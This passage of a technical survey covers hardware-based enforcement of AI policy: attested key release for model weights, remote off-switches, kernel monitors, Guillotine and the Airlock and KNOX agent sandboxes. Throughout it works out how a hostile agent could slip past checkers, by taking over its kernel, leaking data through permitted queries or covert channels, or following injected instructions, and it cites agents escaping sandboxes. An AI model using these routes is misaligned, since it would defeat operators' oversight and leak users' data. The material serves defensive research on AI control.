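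The researchers warn that the proof doesn't establish safety. One of the two guardrails they tried, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent whose harmful replies get past it. The agent isn't measured, so it could bypass the guardrail if it managed to run commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest accepting prompts from the developer but no executable code.

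Llama Guard itself ran on an outside company's servers in these tests. The attestation therefore showed that the wrapper sent the text there and used the answer, but the user still had to trust that company to run the right model.

### From evidence to enforcement

Attestation alone does not prevent anything. To enforce a rule, someone must withhold something the workload needs until the attestation succeeds.

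The WhatsApp app does this with the user's messages. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary TLS connections in a design called TLSLatch. A gate on the client's side lets the first handshake message through and holds back everything else the client sends while the server continues the handshake and produces its attestation. The gate releases the held data if the attestation passes and discards it otherwise. The server's application needs no changes, and an operator who runs the wrong code gets no data to process.

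Whoever controls the attestation check can remove it. Meta writes both the WhatsApp app and the server software that the app checks, so it could drop the check in an update, although researchers who inspect the app might notice. If a policy is meant to restrain a company, someone else must control the check.

### Releasing the key to a model

For an AI model, the thing to withhold can be the key that decrypts its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system in which the model's owner stores the weights in encrypted form on somebody else's servers. A key broker, which they call a key management system, releases the decryption key as follows:

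1. The broker holds the key outside the machine that will run the model.
2. A program in a TEE on that machine opens an encrypted connection to the broker. The host carries the traffic but can't read it.
3. The program sends a signed attestation that contains a temporary public key.
4. The broker verifies the attestation, encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, and sends it back. Only the holder of the matching private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.

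The program in the TEE then decrypts the weights and runs the model. The same program can load many different models. If an operator replaces the program with a version that skips the safety filter, the measurement will be different and the broker will not release the key.

The last step also gives some protection against relay attacks. An attacker who passes on a genuine attestation receives the model's key in a form that only the genuine TEE can decrypt. This protection fails if the attacker has extracted the temporary private key, as in the attack on Cocos AI. It also fails against an operator with a stolen attestation key, who can sign a report containing their own public key.

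Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the broker.

| Where the broker runs | Who could release the key without a valid attestation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | The cloud company, and anyone who can edit the release policy | Trusting the cloud company and securing the account |
| A separate machine that the model's owner controls | The owner, and anyone who breaks into that machine | Building a secure broker that verifies attestations correctly |
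| Inside the TEE, alongside the model | Nobody, unless the TEE or its code is flawed | Keeping the key when the TEE restarts |

The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the owner's administrator account could get the key by editing the release policy, without attacking any TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendations for protecting the most dangerous models effectively require the broker to be inside the TEE.

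These placements protect the owner's model from other people, but they don't restrain an owner who runs the broker and can change its rules. If a regulator wanted a laboratory to run a model only behind a certain filter, the regulator or another independent party would have to decide which measurements qualify for the key, and the laboratory would need to have no other copy of it.

When the owner replaces an approved version of the program because researchers found a flaw in it, the broker has to stop accepting the old version's measurement. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and take the weights. The broker also has to refuse enclaves in debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every key release, and suggest that the owner of a particularly risky model could keep the broker offline except when someone needs to load the model.

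### Control after the key has left

The broker can't take back a key once it has released it. It can refuse the next request, but a TEE that already holds the weights can keep using them unless its code requires further permission. The start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built a prototype that adds this requirement.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian that owns a powerful model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own premises. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, receive reliable figures on how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to switch it off. The institute imagines the United States leasing models to allied countries on these terms.

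Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the prototype, AIGovTool, works. The custodian ships the borrower a server with an SGX enclave that contains no model. When the enclave starts, it attests itself to the custodian's server over TLS, and the custodian then sends the model through the encrypted connection. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has allowance left. A user who has run out must wait for the custodian to grant more. To switch the model off, the custodian shuts down its own server. The enclave then gets no approvals and answers no queries.

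This arrangement fails closed without relying on the borrower's operating system. The borrower can cut the network cable or stop the enclave, but either action leaves them without a working model, because the program that checks the allowance is also the only program that has the weights. In the designs discussed earlier, stopping the checker could instead free the agent to act.

The demonstration measured usage by counting queries, which may be too crude for the policy because one query to a large language model can take far more computation than another. The custodian's server is also a single point of failure, since a fault there would stop the model for every borrower who depended on it.

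The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical image model, on an ordinary Intel processor. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the prototype was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks needed mitigation. Hardware attacks have since become a more serious problem. The prototype used a third-generation Xeon processor, which works with DDR4 memory, and in 2025 Battering RAM broke SGX on DDR4 machines. A borrower with the server on its own premises could have tried the same attack to copy the weights and ignore the off-switch. Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI, the prototype's underlying software, and has moved on to a successor that supports GPUs.

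### The customer list behind a credential

The same approach can restrict what an agent does as well as which model it runs. Suppose the company's files can leave only through another firm's transfer service, which rejects any upload without a valid access token. A broker releases that token only to the attested checker. The checker sends permitted files itself, over an encrypted connection, and never gives the token to the agent.

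The agent can still ask the operating system for a direct network connection and try to upload the customer list, but the transfer service will reject an upload that has no token. Uploads from the host software, or from a copy of the agent on a second server without a checker, would fail for the same reason. Stopping the checker wouldn't help either, because nothing else can send files. The agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding the TEE as long as the token stays inside it.

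This closes routes that only the operator could close before, but it depends on who can issue the token. If the company can log in to the transfer service and create another token, it can give that token to the agent. To prevent this, the firm running the service would have to issue tokens only through the broker, and would need a reason to refuse when its customer asks for an exception.

Withholding the token also works only if every destination requires it. In the original example, the agent sent the list to an arbitrary outside address, and many servers accept uploads from anyone. Those transfers don't need the token, so something on the network would have to block them.

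### Where there is nothing to withhold

A key broker controls the use of one secret, and only while nobody has another copy of that secret or an unencrypted copy of what it protects. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup of a model's weights can defeat the whole system. A laboratory that trains a model outside a TEE also starts with an unencrypted copy. It can destroy that copy after encrypting the weights, but a regulator would struggle to verify that no other copy remained. The alternative is to train the model inside a TEE, so that even its developer never has the unencrypted weights. For the largest models, that would mean protecting thousands of GPUs throughout training.

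If a developer has published a model's weights, no broker can withhold them, and an operator can run the model on an ordinary server with no filter or attestation. A limit on total computation has a similar gap, because someone training a new model from scratch doesn't need a key to anyone else's model and may use machines that no regulator knows about.

Many of an agent's actions don't require a secret. For example, an agent that can run commands on a company's server can delete the customer list or copy it to another folder, and the operating system checks only whether the agent's account has permission.

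## Forcing entry from a more privileged layer

Even if an action requires no secret, a designer can make a check compulsory by preventing the software from carrying out the action directly. Operating systems already restrict ordinary programs this way. For example, a program can't write to a disk directly and has to go through the kernel, which checks the program's permissions first. Designers can restrict the kernel in the same way by moving some of its powers to a more privileged layer.

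### Samsung's kernel protection

Samsung did this to the Linux kernel in its Galaxy phones. *Hypervision Across Worlds* (Azab, Ning and colleagues, 2014) describes a security monitor called TrustZone-based Real-time Kernel Protection (TZ-RKP), which runs in TrustZone's secure world and supervises the kernel in the normal world. When the paper came out, millions of devices were already using TZ-RKP. Earlier tools in the secure world could only inspect the kernel periodically, because TrustZone doesn't let the secure world intercept many important events in the normal world.

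Samsung took two abilities away from the kernel. The first was changing certain processor settings, which a kernel on a 32-bit Arm processor does by writing to control registers with two instructions, MCR and LDC. Samsung replaced each of these instructions that targets a sensitive register with a secure monitor call, which switches the processor to the secure world. The monitor checks the requested value and then writes it for the kernel. Azab and colleagues list four groups of registers that need this protection.

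| Registers | What a hostile kernel could do by writing to them |
|---|---|
| System control | Turn off address translation or move the exception handlers |
| Translation table base | Switch to page tables that the monitor has not checked |
| Domain access control | Disable memory permissions for chosen areas |
| Cache maintenance | Help an attack that poisons the cache |

The second ability was editing the page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach and whether it can write to or execute that memory. A kernel edits page tables with ordinary memory writes, so Samsung had no special instruction to remove. Instead, the monitor makes the memory that holds them read-only. It can locate them because the kernel must send it a request before using a new set. From then on, the kernel has to send every change to the monitor, which either makes the change or rejects it.

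A hostile kernel might try to bypass this by giving the same physical memory a second, writable address. The monitor therefore tracks how the system uses each 4-kilobyte page and how many addresses lead to it. It refuses to create a writable address for a page that holds kernel code or page tables. It also refuses to accept a page as a page table while a program can still write to it.

### Keeping the removed instructions out

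An attacker who took over the kernel would want to put the missing instructions back. Azab and colleagues argue that this is impossible as long as three conditions hold:

1. Only the memory that holds verified kernel code can run privileged instructions. An Arm setting called Privileged eXecute Never forbids it everywhere else.
2. That memory is read-only.
3. Nothing in that memory matches the encoding of a removed instruction.

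Samsung could check the third condition because Arm instructions have fixed lengths, start at regular positions, and include the target register in their bits. A tool can search the kernel word by word and find every match. On Intel and AMD's x86 processors, an instruction can start at any byte, so an attacker might jump into the middle of a harmless instruction and run a forbidden one. Samsung's method would therefore be harder to copy on most AI servers.

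The two restrictions depend on each other. Control of the page tables keeps the kernel's code read-only, and the missing instructions keep the kernel from switching to different page tables. Both have to be in place from the start, so the phone's bootloader checks the kernel's signature before loading it, and Samsung signs only kernels it has modified. An ordinary kernel would still have all its instructions and would never need to call the monitor. Kernels can also load modules later, so Samsung limits these to a predefined set and removes the same instructions from them.

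The monitor stopped Motochopper and vroot, two of the attacks that Azab and colleagues tested. People used these tools to gain administrator rights on their own phones, so the monitor restrained device owners as well as malware. A regulator would want an AI policy to restrain owners too. Samsung could do this because it built the phone and decided which kernels to sign. A regulator would need similar control over a server, or the help of a company that has it.

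### Results and costs

The researchers also wrote their own attacks, using two known flaws that let a program write to kernel memory. Attempts to overwrite the kernel's code and page tables and malicious requests to the monitor all failed. But the attacks did overwrite other kernel data, because they caused the kernel to make writes that it was allowed to make. Towelroot, a real attack that TZ-RKP cannot stop, gained administrator rights this way by changing the field that records a process's credentials.

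A round trip to the secure world took about 2,000 processor cycles on the test phone. Scores on nine benchmarking tools worsened by 0.19 to 7.65 per cent. Apps took 0.15 to 0.52 seconds longer to open the first time, with the camera the slowest, and start-up took 24.3 seconds instead of 21.7. These figures come from an early development version.

Samsung reduced the overhead by having the kernel send some page-table changes in groups. It also lets the kernel fill in a new process's tables without supervision, and the monitor checks them before their first use. Azab and colleagues add that a manufacturer may suspend the protection for certain operations to save time. Such an exemption would violate Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked.

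TZ-RKP does not examine network traffic, so it would not stop the agent in the example from sending the customer list, but a designer could extend the technique to cover this. Azab and colleagues propose making a device controller's registers read-only if the kernel reaches them through memory, and the same could be done with the network card's registers. The kernel could then send a packet only through a request to the monitor.

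If the monitor handled each packet separately, the switches alone could use more than half of one processor core. At 3 gigahertz, 2,000 cycles take two-thirds of a microsecond, and a 10-gigabit link can send a full-size packet every 1.2 microseconds. Grouping packets would reduce this load. The monitor would also need code to operate the network card, and anyone relying on the monitor would have to trust that code. *SKEE*, a later security design for Arm processors, makes a similar objection to putting security tools in a hypervisor.

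The method doesn't require TrustZone. Some device models run the monitor in a thin hypervisor instead of the secure world, according to Samsung's security division (Samsung Knox, 2016). *Sprobes*, an academic design from 2014, also restricts the kernel to approved code, working from the secure world. It needed only 12 hooks in Linux 2.6.38 to enforce its five rules, but the demonstration ran in an emulator, not on a phone.

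### A privileged layer inside a confidential virtual machine

On a rented server, the layer with more privileges than the guest's kernel is usually the operator's hypervisor, which a customer using confidential computing does not trust. AMD's virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) let the customer put a trusted layer inside the protected virtual machine instead. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how VMPLs work.

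The four levels run from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3, and the reverse map table stores each level's permissions for each page. When the guest accepts a new page, only VMPL0 can use it. VMPL0 can then grant access to the less privileged levels, but no level can increase its own permissions. A guest kernel running at VMPL2 still controls its applications, but it can't read or change memory that VMPL0 has kept for itself.

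A small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) often runs at VMPL0 and is part of the virtual machine's launch measurement. The processor allows only software at VMPL0 to accept a new memory page or create the saved state that a new virtual processor needs. A guest kernel at a less privileged level has to ask the SVSM to do either, and the SVSM can refuse. The processor rejects forbidden instructions from the kernel, whereas Samsung had to search the kernel for them.

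Other researchers have used the levels for protections closer to Samsung's. *Cabin* (2024) points out that the permissions distinguish between code run by the guest's kernel and code run by its applications, so a higher level can prevent the kernel from running unapproved code. *PS-UIE* (2026), which checks the integrity of programs running in a virtual machine, cites earlier systems that use the SVSM to manage keys and protect the kernel.

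*SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, notes that VMPL0 can also hold a security-enforcing hypervisor. Hecate, a research system from 2022, puts a small hypervisor there so that an unmodified operating system can run at a less privileged level. VeriSMo, from 2024, is a security module for VMPL0 with machine-checked proofs of its correctness. Intel offers a comparable arrangement in newer versions of TDX, called TD partitioning, in which one protected machine can contain a small hypervisor and up to three virtual machines that it manages.

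A company could put its policy checker at VMPL0 and the agent, with its kernel, at VMPL2. Even if the agent took over that kernel, it could not read the checker's keys or edit the list of permitted addresses. But sending a file doesn't require any operation that the processor reserves for VMPL0. Network traffic leaves through pages that the guest shares with the host, and Asad and colleagues note that these pages bypass the reverse map table, which stores each level's permissions. The agent could therefore send the customer list through the host's virtual network card without involving the checker. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the virtual machine no ordinary network device and ensure that the host never supplied one.

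The host also influences when the trusted layer runs. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that only one level can be active on a virtual processor at a time, and that the guest can ask the hypervisor to switch levels. If the hypervisor refuses, the kernel can't use a page that VMPL0 has yet to accept, so the system fails closed for memory. But a checker at VMPL0 meant to inspect the agent every few milliseconds would not run.

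### Governable AI

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, apply the approach to AI that controls physical equipment. They assume an AI with unlimited intelligence that wants to cause a catastrophe and knows the system's entire source code. They don't expect training or human supervision to contain such an AI, partly because a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to react.

The main example is a car. The AI runs on one computer, and a separate controller connects to the cameras, steering and brakes. The AI can send commands only to the controller, where a program called the rule enforcement module checks them against a set of rules and the state of the car. The module can pass a command on, replace it with a safe one, or do nothing. For instance, if the AI commands a turn that is too sharp for the current speed, the module reduces the steering angle to the permitted maximum.

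The module is deterministic, and its rules can't use recursion or probabilities, so it is easier to test and verify. Transport specialists can write the rules in something close to ordinary language, and an interpreter translates them for the module.

Wang and colleagues call the supporting system the governable secure super-platform. It is built on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that helps a computer check each piece of software it loads during start-up. The controller accepts a rule enforcement module and its rules only if both have valid signatures. The signing computers stay offline, and the signing keys never leave dedicated chips in USB devices. The design can require several officials to sign a change to the rules. It doesn't use an enclave, so nothing shields the running module from the controller's operating system.

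The formal proof rests on three assumptions about the system, along with standard assumptions about signatures and hash functions:

- **H1:** The AI and the equipment it controls are on physically separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI can attack through software and networks but not physically.
- **H3:** People can write rules that keep the equipment safe if the system fully enforces them.

The proof first shows that the loaded module is the one its developers signed, because otherwise the signature check would have failed. The same reasoning applies to the rules. When the car is in state *s*, the signed module turns any command *c* into a corrected command, rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*), where *q* is the signed set of rules. Under H3, a set of rules exists for which this corrected command is always acceptable. The proof concludes that the equipment receives an acceptable command whatever the AI sends.

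The cryptographic part therefore establishes only that the right files are in place. The safety of the result depends almost entirely on H3, a demanding assumption. The formal version treats silence from the AI as a command to do nothing, and the corrected command must still be acceptable. If a child runs into the road and the AI sends nothing, the rules alone must make the car brake. Wang and colleagues regard the completeness of the rules as a matter for governance, which is reasonable but leaves the most difficult part of the safety argument unproved.

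The proof also doesn't cover the possibility that the AI reaches the brakes without going through the module. Wang and colleagues argue separately and informally that the AI could do this only by compromising the controller's operating system, and that trusted computing prevents this. But the TPM helps check software as it loads, and a correctly signed operating system can still contain a flaw. Azab and colleagues make this point about Samsung's phones, where trusted boot can't guarantee the kernel's integrity once the kernel starts to interact with attackers. The AI in this threat model knows the controller's source code and can continually send it commands, so it has ample opportunity to find such a flaw.

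Wang and colleagues also claim that an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key, but nobody has proved that. Signature schemes such as RSA are secure because no one has published a fast enough way to factor large numbers on existing computers, and such an AI might discover one.

The team built a prototype from existing tools. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, planned routes across grids with blocked squares. When it proposed an illegal move, the rule enforcement module prompted it to try again. The team tested 10 random maps of each size 10 times. The model alone succeeded 90 per cent of the time on 3×3 grids, 70 per cent on 5×5 and 10 per cent on 7×7. With the module, it always succeeded. This shows the module can correct mistakes when a simple rule identifies every one, but the experiment didn't test a model that was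 trying to defeat the module.

In other tests, Linux refused to run an altered copy of the module or read altered rules. The team also tried to bypass the module with a program that represented a malicious AI. When the program tried to open the file that gives access to the equipment, a check in the Linux kernel blocked it because only the module's process may open a file with that name. Wang and colleagues say the check blocks even a program with administrator rights. However, an administrator can normally create a second file with a different name for the same device, because Linux identifies a device by its number. Their published code checks only the name, so it would apparently let a program open the second file.

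### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new processors as well as new software to contain a hostile AI model. According to *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025), the motivation is that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement.

On an ordinary processor, a hypervisor and its guests use the same cores and may leave traces in shared caches. A model could study these traces to learn how the hypervisor works. Guillotine therefore gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory, with no wires connecting the model's cores to that memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, or turn it off. It can also prevent the model from creating new executable code.

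The model's cores have no direct connection to the network, disks or GPUs, so an agent could not send the customer list directly even if it controlled all the software on those cores. To use one of these devices, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device itself. The model can use only the devices to which the hypervisor has granted it access, through what Mickens and colleagues call ports.

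A misbehaviour detector examines the model's inputs, outputs and internal state. Mickens and colleagues suggest several existing techniques for it but otherwise leave its design open, even though it is part of the trusted computing base. Depending on its findings, the system can move between six levels of isolation:

1. Standard operation, in which the model uses its ports under the usual restrictions.
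2. Probation, with tighter restrictions or more logging.
3. Severed, with every port closed but the model's cores still on for inspection.
4. Offline, with the machine powered down and its cables physically disconnected.
5. Decapitation, which damages the cables so that someone has to replace them.
6. Immolation, which destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or other physical means.

Seven human administrators oversee the system. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three can tighten it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

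The paper describes an architecture but reports no prototype or measurements, so it gives no estimate of how much the extra step between the model and its GPUs would slow a large model. A chip company would have to manufacture the special processors. Mickens and colleagues also recommend formally verifying the hypervisor, which they acknowledge takes a great deal of work.

Guillotine protects nobody if companies run their models on other machines, so the Guillotine paper proposes laws that would require it for models posing systemic risk, with remote attestation and inspections to check compliance. Under the proposal, companies that used it properly would also have less legal liability if their models still caused harm. This incentive matters because Guillotine would raise operating costs and make the model less convenient to use. Unlike an ordinary server, a Guillotine machine identifies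 itself as the host of a potentially dangerous AI whenever it opens an encrypted connection, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine machines.

### Permitted actions and the start of the machine

A privileged layer can only enforce rules about what it can detect. In the Samsung tests, the monitor detected changes to kernel code but couldn't detect when a permitted write to kernel data was part of an attack. Abdollahi and colleagues similarly state that Airlock's guarantees don't establish the intent behind actions the policy permits.

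Suppose the policy lets the agent send queries to an outside search service. The agent could hide 20 bytes of the customer list in each query and send a one-megabyte list in 50,000 queries, all of which the checker would permit. A query limit would slow the leak but might also interfere with the agent's work. Wang and colleagues face less of this problem because a steering angle is just a number. To judge the meaning of a message, the checker would probably need its own AI model, and would lose the simplicity that makes the rule enforcement module easy to verify.

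The layer must also stay correct while it runs. Azab and colleagues mention an earlier attack that exploited a programming error in a TrustZone interface, and TZ-RKP would fail if someone took over the secure world that way. Formal verification reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't cover faults in the hardware. For example, the privilege levels in SEV-SNP depend on the reverse map table. An attack like Fabricked, which lets the host alter that table, could expose the memory of even a bug-free module at VMPL0.

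Finally, someone has to load the layer before the software it supervises. Samsung controlled how its phones started and wanted them to follow the rule. On a company's own server, the operator chooses what to start and can run the agent on a second machine without the layer. A law like the one Mickens and colleagues propose would forbid this, but inspectors would still have to find the second machine.

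## Making a protected machine the workload's only way out

An agent that controls the kernel of a confidential virtual machine can bypass even a more privileged checker by sending data through memory the machine shares with the host. Airlock, which Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, removes that shared memory. It runs the agent and the policy checker in separate confidential virtual machines, and the agent's machine can share memory only with the checker's.

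Abdollahi and colleagues justify such a strict design by citing incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their sandboxes, including several that OpenAI reported from its own training systems. They assume that the agent may be malicious from the start, controls the kernel of its own machine, and may cooperate with a malicious host.

### How Airlock closes the other routes

Airlock adapts OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under a policy. In OpenShell, the agent runs in a sandbox beside a small helper program, the broker, which intercepts the agent's network calls and forwards them to a supervisor. The supervisor checks each call against the policy, opens the real connection and passes the data along.

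OpenShell normally relies on host software to separate the sandbox from the supervisor, so an agent that took over the host could rewrite the supervisor's rules. Putting the sandbox and supervisor in one confidential virtual machine wouldn't help, because the agent could take over that machine's kernel.

Airlock gives them separate machines under Arm CCA, in which trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls the memory of every protected virtual machine. The researchers extended this firmware so that it also controls how two machines connect:

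1. The kernel of each machine gives the firmware a policy. The policy identifies the other machine by its measurement, lists the memory and signals they may share, and marks the agent's machine as restricted, which means that it may share no memory with the host.
2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the measurements match the machines that are running.
3. It makes one block of memory, 32 megabytes in the tests, available to both machines and to nothing else.
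4. It removes the memory that the agent's machine has been sharing with the host, and refuses any later request to share more.

Nobody can change the policies after that, so an agent that later takes over its kernel can't restore the old connection. The agent can't act before the fourth step either, because its machine loads its main file system through the new block of memory.

That block carries two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files. They work much like the devices that Linux virtual machines already use, so agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run without changes. The firmware also delivers the signals that notify one machine when the other has sent something, so these signals don't pass through the host. The host still allocates memory and controls when each machine runs.

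Everything that passes between the agent's machine and the outside world must therefore go through the supervisor, as complete mediation requires. The agent cannot bypass the supervisor because it has no network card or disk to use instead.

### The customer list in Airlock

The customer list is a file on a disk that the supervisor's machine controls. When the agent tries to open the file, a monitor in that machine checks the request against the paths that the agent may read or write. The company could forbid access to the file, but suppose the agent needs it for its work.

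The agent now tries to send the list to the forbidden address. The broker forwards the request, and the supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the network policy. The address isn't among the policy's allowed destinations, so the supervisor doesn't open a connection. The log has separate entries for what the agent requested and what left the supervisor's machine, so an auditor can confirm that nothing went out.

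If the agent took over its kernel and disabled the broker, it could write anything into the shared memory, but the supervisor would check the result like any other untrusted request. The agent's machine can't open a connection to the supervisor's machine, because the supervisor only connects outward to the broker.

A permitted transfer, to a business partner's upload service, takes more steps:

1. The agent asks for a connection to the service and supplies an access key. The key is a fake that the supervisor gave it.
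2. The supervisor checks the request against the policy and approves it.
3. A logging program in the supervisor's machine sends a record of the connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. The connection stays closed until the service returns a signed receipt.
4. The supervisor opens the connection through its own network card, replaces the fake key with the real one, and sends the file.
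5. The partner's reply comes back to the supervisor, which passes it to the agent.

The real key never enters the agent's machine, so even if the agent found another way onto the network, it couldn't log in to the partner's service. The partner could undo this protection by repeating the key in a reply. A broker gives the same protection by releasing an access token only to attested code.

The file rules differ by user, and the monitor relies on the kernel of the agent's machine to identify which user is making a request. An agent that controlled the kernel could presumably label its request as the administrator's. The monitor would then apply the broader rules that Airlock sets for the administrator instead of the company's rules for the agent. To be sure that the agent couldn't read the customer list, a company would have to make sure that neither set of rules allowed access to it.

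### What attestation proves about the pair

Airlock's attestation covers more than the code in a TEE, because the firmware includes the connection policy in the report for the supervisor's machine. A verifier learns four things:

- which software the supervisor's machine started with;
- which agent's machine it is paired with;
- that only these two machines have access to their shared memory;
- that the agent's machine shares no memory with the host.

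The report is also the first record in the log. It contains a hash of the certificate for the key used to write log entries, so someone who copied the report to the start of a false log would still lack the matching key.

The log is designed to survive a break-in at the supervisor's machine. An intruder could write false entries from then on but couldn't alter what the outside service already held. Each new HTTPS connection waits for its receipt, so the intruder couldn't hide connections made before the break-in. The logging program sends records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups every two seconds by default, without delaying the agent, so the intruder could erase the last few seconds of these. When nothing is happening, the program sends an entry every ten seconds so an auditor can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

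For network traffic, the log records destinations but not contents. An auditor could see that the agent read the customer list and then contacted the partner, but could not tell whether it sent the list.

An operator can still run a copy of the agent in an ordinary virtual machine beside the protected pair. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use the evidence to check that a request comes from an agent that an attested supervisor confines under a known policy. If enough websites refused other agents, operators would have a reason to use Airlock. The website would need to examine the policy as well as the attestation, because Airlock lets its user choose the rules.

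### What the tests measured

No processor with CCA was on sale, so the researchers used an emulator to check that the design worked. They measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, using software in place of the missing hardware features. They call the results a best-effort approximation.

The main test used 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a set of tasks for personal AI agents. Four mainly used the disk, four used memory and computation, and four used the network. An agent called OpenClaw did each task six times in each configuration, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, called over the internet, as its model. In the baseline, OpenShell and the agent shared one protected machine.

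| Measurement | One machine | Airlock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Mean time per task, with the audit ledger | Not applicable | 95.0 s | +11% over one machine |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |

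The overall slowdown is small because the agent spends more than 70 per cent of its time waiting for the model. The 7 per cent figure is imprecise, because the agent doesn't take the same steps each time. On the disk tasks it finished 4 per cent faster under Airlock, but it took an average of 7.7 steps instead of 8.7. Local processing time per step is a better guide, and it rose by 28 per cent. Some of that increase may come from how the researchers divided the board. The baseline machine had three processor cores and 3 gigabytes of memory, whereas under Airlock the agent's machine had two cores and 2 gigabytes, and the supervisor's had the rest.

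Most of the delay the ledger adds comes from waiting for receipts. Each new HTTPS connection waited an average of 259 milliseconds, and a task opened an average of 14.6 connections, for a total of 3.8 seconds per task.

Programs in the two machines exchanged data through sockets at rates 51 to 70 per cent lower than two programs in one machine did. Even the lowest rate, 4.1 gigabits per second, was more than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card could carry, so the agent's internet traffic wouldn't have been slowed. Traffic could be slowed on a server with a much faster card.

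Most disk operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent. The exception was small writes where the program waits for each one to reach the disk before continuing, as many databases do. Throughput for these writes fell by 35 per cent, and the median delay was 2.5 times as long.

All these measurements concern speed. The researchers defend Airlock's security by reasoning about what the firmware allows, and they report no trial in which an attacker or a hostile agent tried to get out. They didn't check whether the agent completed its tasks correctly either.

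The reasoning supports the claim that the design leaves no other exit for ordinary network and file requests, but it is weaker evidence that the code has no flaws. About 9,500 lines of Airlock's new code run in the firmware or the supervisor's machine, alongside a complete Linux kernel and OpenShell's supervisor. This falls far short of Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the mechanism completely. The program that serves files is particularly exposed because a hostile kernel can send it any request. Abdollahi and colleagues themselves call agents experts at exploiting security defects.

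### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock doesn't stop the agent from misusing a permitted service. In the tests, for example, the agent had to send its working text to OpenAI's servers to get answers from the model. If it summarised the customer list, the list would leave the company by a permitted route.

The researchers also don't claim to close every covert channel. The agent's machine still hands control to the host when it reads certain settings of its virtual devices, and a cooperating host could extract data from the values or timing of those reads. The customer list could leak this way without the agent or the host tampering with the supervisor. Because the leak requires both the host's operator and the agent to take part, it is less of a concern for a company that runs its own host and wants to restrain its agent than it is for a regulator.

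Airlock does not guarantee availability or resistance to physical attacks. But it fails closed if the host stops the supervisor's machine, because that also cuts off the agent.

Files on disk need separate protection, or the host might read the customer list from storage. The researchers tried an encrypted file system that also detects old copies of data. On their board, it reduced read speed from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, mainly because the board has no encryption hardware. They expect current Arm processors to do much better.

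Airlock would also be hard to move to the servers that companies already own. On Intel TDX, the shared memory and signals could become part of Intel's own software module. Moving it to AMD SEV-SNP would be harder, and the researchers suggest using SEV-SNP's privilege levels inside a single virtual machine instead. Each version would need the chip manufacturer's help. Among Arm processors, they name NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as suitable.

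### KNOX and the agent's plan

In October 2026, Duddu and colleagues published KNOX, which is unrelated to Samsung's product of the same name. KNOX keeps the agent and its checker in one machine protected by Intel TDX, and runs the models on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It divides the agent into a planner, which receives only the user's request, and an executor, which does the work and reads outside material.

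Before the executor starts, the planner lists the expected tool calls in order, with their parameters. The monitor then hashes each call the executor proposes, and the tool runs only if that hash matches the hash of the next call on the list.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email the customer list to a manager. The plan contains two calls, one to read the file and one to send it to the manager. If a hidden instruction in the file causes the executor to use an outside address instead, the second call no longer matches the plan, so the monitor blocks it and records the attempt. The monitor would also block an email to an approved partner if the plan didn't include it, whereas a list of permitted addresses would let it through.

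Exact matching rarely allows a call whose content depends on what the agent has just read, such as sending an email that contains a summary. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, but they argue that in a test environment the share of blocked actions is useful information for a regulator.

The tests of KNOX used 40 simulated applications with 333 tools, which returned placeholder responses. Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters served as executors. The monitor blocked every attempted departure from the plan and allowed every call that matched it. The checks added less than 1 per cent to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEEs.

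Compliance with a law is harder to check than compliance with a plan, so KNOX uses another language model to judge whether a disclosure complies with the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) or the United States' health privacy law (HIPAA). The judge caught every disclosure that broke the rules with two of the executors, and 81.8 per cent with the third, Gemma-3-12B. It wrongly blocked 4 to 10 per cent of lawful disclosures, depending on the executor.

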